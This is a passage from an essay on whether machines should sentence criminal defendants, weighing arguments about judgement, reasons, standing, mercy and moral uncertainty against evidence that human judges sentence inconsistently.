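The argument from uncodifiability still leaves the problem of checking the machine's decisions. If no rule gives the right answers, the machine's answers can't be checked against a rule. People with good judgement have to review its decisions one by one, and they must also have chosen the examples it learned from. A thousand good decisions are encouraging, but they don't guarantee that the system will pick out the hostel residents' letter in the next file, and several of the models that Kilov and colleagues tested were worse than people at finding what mattered in new cases. Human judges may miss such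 details too, though the public has much more experience of how judges go wrong.

Some people welcome the idea that judging can't be codified because it protects human judges, but it would also make the law less predictable. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, a 1977 law review article, D'Amato asks whether the rule of law is possible or whether people are always subject to the individual judge. He proposes to test this by asking whether a computer could do a judge's job. If the law and the facts settle a case, a computer that has both should be able to reach the result. If the decision also requires knowledge that the judge can't put into words, a burglar can't work out in advance how much his old conviction will count against him, because part of the answer exists only in the judge's head.

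### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

Suppose a machine sentences a thousand burglars and a panel of excellent judges agrees with every sentence. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave an argument in 2015 that would still count against using it. They were writing about autonomous weapons, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The argument goes roughly like this:

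1. Whoever makes a grave decision about another person, such as whether to kill him, should make it for the right reasons as well as getting it right.
2. To act for a reason, one needs certain mental states. On one account these are a belief and a desire, and on another the ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an action.
3. Machines have none of these states.
4. A machine therefore can't act for the right reasons, even if it does exactly what a good person would do.
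5. So there is something wrong with letting a machine make grave decisions, though much better results might outweigh it.

They support the first premise with the example of a sociopathic soldier. He follows the laws of war perfectly, but the deaths of the people he kills mean nothing to him. Many people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, even if he never killed anyone a good soldier would have spared.

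The obvious reply is that the people affected are owed the right decision, whatever the motive behind it. A judge who cares only about promotion might still make sure that each of her sentences is correct, because she knows that a higher court will review them. A burglar who deserves eighteen months and gets that sentence is no worse off because of her ambition. We may think less of her, but it is hard to say how she has wronged him.

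The unease about the sociopath may come from doubts about how he would behave. A man who doesn't care about killing might stop following the rules when nobody is watching. If we imagine that he would always follow them, much of the unease disappears, though perhaps not all.

The burglar does have a complaint if his sentence depended on the wrong facts. Suppose another judge gives him eighteen months because he supports a rival football club, and eighteen months happens to be right. That judge would have given him the same for stealing a bicycle. The ambitious judge would have given him less for the bicycle, because she had to get that sentence right too. A defendant is owed a correct sentence that also depends on what he did, and a machine might provide that without having any motives. Weizenbaum's remark about unacceptable bases is best read this way too. Nobody should accept a sentence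 that a program bases on the burglar's postcode, even if the sentence is right, and researchers can test for this by changing the postcode and checking whether the sentence changes.

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, a paper against AI judges, argues that they would fail to meet an expectation we have of judges even if nobody could tell their decisions from human ones. It starts by comparing correlative with causal reasoning. For instance, a model fitted to past cases may add six months for burgling an occupied house because such burglaries tended to get longer sentences, while a judge should add them because the burglar terrified the owner. This difference would matter if the owner was deaf and slept through the burglary, since the judge might then add less. But if the machine also added less, and kept agreeing with the judge in every variation anyone could think of,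 the defendant would seem to lose very little by being sentenced by the machine.

The argument from weapons also leaves out the people who design the machine. When a judge applies the federal sentencing table, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's reasons for adding five levels for a pistol help to explain the sentence, even though the table has no beliefs or desires. A machine's decision can likewise rest on a person's reasons. This is less plausible for a system that learned its own weights, because nobody had a reason for any particular weight.

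In Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), two law professors disagree about whether only the result of judging matters. Eugene Volokh thinks that "wise, merciful, compassionate, and judicious is as it does". If people find these qualities in a computer's work, he doesn't care whether the computer has them. Ian Kerr replied that "the process is the point of the exercise". Volokh's view is more convincing for a written ruling on what a contract means than for a sentencing hearing. There, the defendant speaks to someone who is about to take away years of his life, and he may reasonably care who is listening.

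### Who may judge whom?

Weizenbaum wrote that people dehumanise a person whenever they treat him as less than a whole person. He accepted that a surgeon has to keep some distance from her patient while she operates, but thought she should never quite forget that he is a person. Above all, he thought nobody should lead the patient to see himself as a mere object. He feared that psychotherapy by computer would have this effect, and a burglar sentenced by a program might also come to see himself as an object.

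Buchanan (1976), a computer scientist at Stanford, condensed Weizenbaum's book into a short argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. In his summary, Weizenbaum holds that it is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience can't be described in language. Weizenbaum concludes that it is wrong to use computers for tasks that require such understanding. Buchanan pointed out that people sometimes want to be anonymous, for example when they vote. A defendant from an unpopular minority might also prefer a judge who doesn't know what he looks like.

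Buchanan also objected that Weizenbaum seemed to think some moral refusals need no explanation. McCarthy similarly asked him to define the "obscenity" he saw in certain research. They were right to press him, because anyone who claims that a machine lacks the standing to judge should be able to say what a human judge can do that it can't. The usual answers are that a human judge can forgive, blame, show mercy and be judged in return.

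Courts don't forgive people. A burglary victim can forgive the burglar, but a judge can't do it for her, so being unable to forgive doesn't make a machine a worse judge than a human.

A year in prison differs from a year in quarantine partly because it expresses condemnation of the prisoner. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in the 1960s that this condemnation is part of what makes something a punishment. P. F. Strawson connected blame to attitudes like resentment, which people feel because they expect some goodwill from each other, and a machine has neither the resentment nor the expectation.

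But the judge condemns him on behalf of the public, and her condemnation counts even if her mind is elsewhere. People also pay speeding fines triggered by a camera, and they don't complain that the camera didn't blame them. Punishment without human blame would be harder to accept for a rape, where the victim may want a person to tell the offender to his face that what he did was wrong. A judge could read out a sentence that software had calculated, but her words would be hollow if she thought the sentence unjust and had no power to change it. Judges already face this problem when the law sets a mandatory minimum.

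People can also lose the standing to blame others through hypocrisy, as when a thief condemns another thief for stealing. A machine is less open to this objection than many humans are, because it has committed no crimes itself.

Mercy means punishing someone less than he deserves, out of compassion. Philosophers have long found this puzzling. If dying of cancer is a good reason to give one burglar a shorter sentence, it is an equally good reason for the next dying burglar, and a rule could include it. If there is no good reason, it seems unfair to release one man and keep the other in prison. Thomsen's approach can handle cases where illness is a good reason, because software can give illness any role that our theory of sentencing gives it.

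Some people would object that mercy is a gift. On this view, the dying burglar isn't entitled to a shorter sentence, but someone with the right to punish him chooses not to use it in full. A machine has no such right to give up. But the judge gets that right from the state, which could automate sentencing and still let a governor or a court reduce a sentence out of mercy.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge should be subject to judgment themselves. A judge or juror who sends a burglar to prison lives under the same law and could one day be a defendant too. A machine can't go to prison and has no life for a conviction to ruin. The argument would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, because it concerns the relationship between the judge and the judged.

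It isn't obvious why the possibility that a judge could be put on trial matters so much. If it makes judges more careful, we should expect better verdicts from them, and we should compare those verdicts with the machine's. If it matters because it expresses equality, a very remote possibility seems to be enough, since hardly any federal judge will ever be on trial for selling heroin. A judge with a week to live won't face trial for anything, yet nobody would cancel the sentences she gives that week. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that she still belongs to the community that lives under the law, whatever her own chances of being tried. But so do the legislators who approve a sentencing formula and the engineers who program it, and the formula will apply to a legislator's son if he burgles a house.

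The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the people who approved the formula never looked at this burglar's case. But it suggests that a simple public formula is less objectionable than an opaque system, since citizens can at least recognise the formula as their own.

The ideal of role reversal also fails in the other direction. American federal law bars people from juries if they have been convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unless their civil rights have been restored. Someone with a serious record can therefore be judged by others for the rest of his life without ever being allowed to serve on a jury. Anyone persuaded by the role-reversal argument should want to change this, whether or not they think machines should judge people.

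Standing matters less in decisions that are not supposed to pass moral judgement. A landlord has no authority to punish Lena for her burglary, so the same lack of authority is no objection to using his software. The argument is strongest in criminal courts, and perhaps in parole hearings where a prisoner claims to have earned his release.

Paar (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argues that AI and judicial decision-making are structurally incompatible, and that better technology won't change this. Allowing AI judges would require a radical rethinking of the judiciary's role in democratic societies. Whether so drastic a change is justified depends partly on how well the present system treats defendants.

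### The case for automated sentencing

Defenders of automated sentencing often answer such objections with what Cox (2026) calls the Better Decision Argument. On this view, the principles that seem to give people a right to a human decision really give them a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

Thomsen argues that a properly designed system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest. He concludes that we should use the system unless there are reasons against it. He thinks most of the usual objections fail because they apply equally to people. For example, critics complain that algorithms are opaque. Thomsen's test of transparency is whether someone can reliably predict the output from the input, and human judges often fail it. Vincent Chiao, a legal philosopher who defends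 algorithmic sentencing, has also questioned whether human judges are more transparent than algorithms.

There is good evidence that human judges are inconsistent. In a 1974 study, fifty federal judges in and around New York received the same twenty case files and said what sentence they would give in each. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In a German experiment published in 2006, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked legal professionals to roll dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. The researchers had loaded the dice. Those who rolled a high number suggested about eight months on average, and those who rolled a low number suggested about five.

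The judges in these studies were working on paper, and they may be more careful when a real person is standing in front of them. The extortion study is also older than the federal guidelines, which Congress introduced partly to reduce such differences. Still, it is hard to defend a gap of seventeen years between sentences for the same file, or three extra months because of a dice roll.

Greater consistency in sentencing is not necessarily an improvement. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg points out in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* that someone who wants offenders to get the punishment they deserve shouldn't always welcome uniform sentences, since they may all be too harsh.

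This is why how the system is built matters. *Predicting Proportionality* (Chiao, 2018) proposed using an algorithm to predict the sentence that judges would typically give, much as the Malaysian software does. Thomsen rejects this because he thinks past sentences were often far too harsh. He wants people to program the system by hand from a theory of just sentencing.

But people disagree about the right theory. Thomsen suggests treating this disagreement as uncertainty and hedging. A judge might be 55 per cent confident in one theory and 45 per cent in another. Under her favourite theory, the first of two sentences is slightly better, but under the other theory it is horrendous. It seems reasonable for her to choose the second sentence, because she loses little if her favourite theory is right and avoids a terrible mistake if it is wrong.

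For a computer, Thomsen turns this into a calculation. Suppose we give three theories probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 per cent, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

Thomsen admits that this is too simple, because many theories consider it worse to punish too much than too little. The answer turns out to depend heavily on how we count mistakes:

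| How bad a wrong sentence is | Best sentence |
|---|---|
| It grows with the square of the error | 101 days |
| Each day too many is as bad as each day too few | 135 days |
| Each day too many is three times as bad as each day too few | 30 days |

In the second row, 135 days is best because any shorter sentence is more likely to be too short than too long, and any longer one is more likely to be too long than too short. This result assumes that errors count linearly and equally under the theories. Thomsen says the simple average rests on that assumption, but the average is right if errors count by their squares.

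Every row uses the same probabilities and the same three recommendations. As Thomsen says, a computer is better than a judge at this arithmetic, but someone still has to decide that the first theory deserves 45 per cent and choose a row, and the choice of row can more than quadruple the sentence. Writing these choices down where people could argue about them would be an advance, but sentencing would still require moral judgement.

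Hedging also makes a sentence harder to explain. None of the three theories recommends 101 days, so a human judge who chose it couldn't justify it by appealing to any one of them. Cox argues that judges are sometimes uncertain what they ought to do, and that this gives us reason to doubt a popular argument for human judges. According to that argument, only humans can give defendants the kind of explanation they are owed.

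### Who would write the program?

Thomsen concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that perhaps we should not try it. He worries about penal populism, in which politicians win votes by appealing to the public's uninformed wish for harsher punishment. He argues that this has made sentences longer for decades in some countries, and that judges have used their discretion to soften the effect. If politicians influence the design of the software, it will be at least as harsh as the law is now, and no judge will moderate it.

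Something similar has already happened in Louisiana, where the legislature made a low TIGER score compulsory for parole. This took away the parole board's power to disagree with the software, and it didn't require the software to become harsher.

The worry depends on judges being more lenient than politicians, which isn't true everywhere. Many American states elect their judges, and Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. A burglar in such a state might get a shorter sentence under a formula the legislature adopted in a politically quiet year than from a judge facing voters in November.
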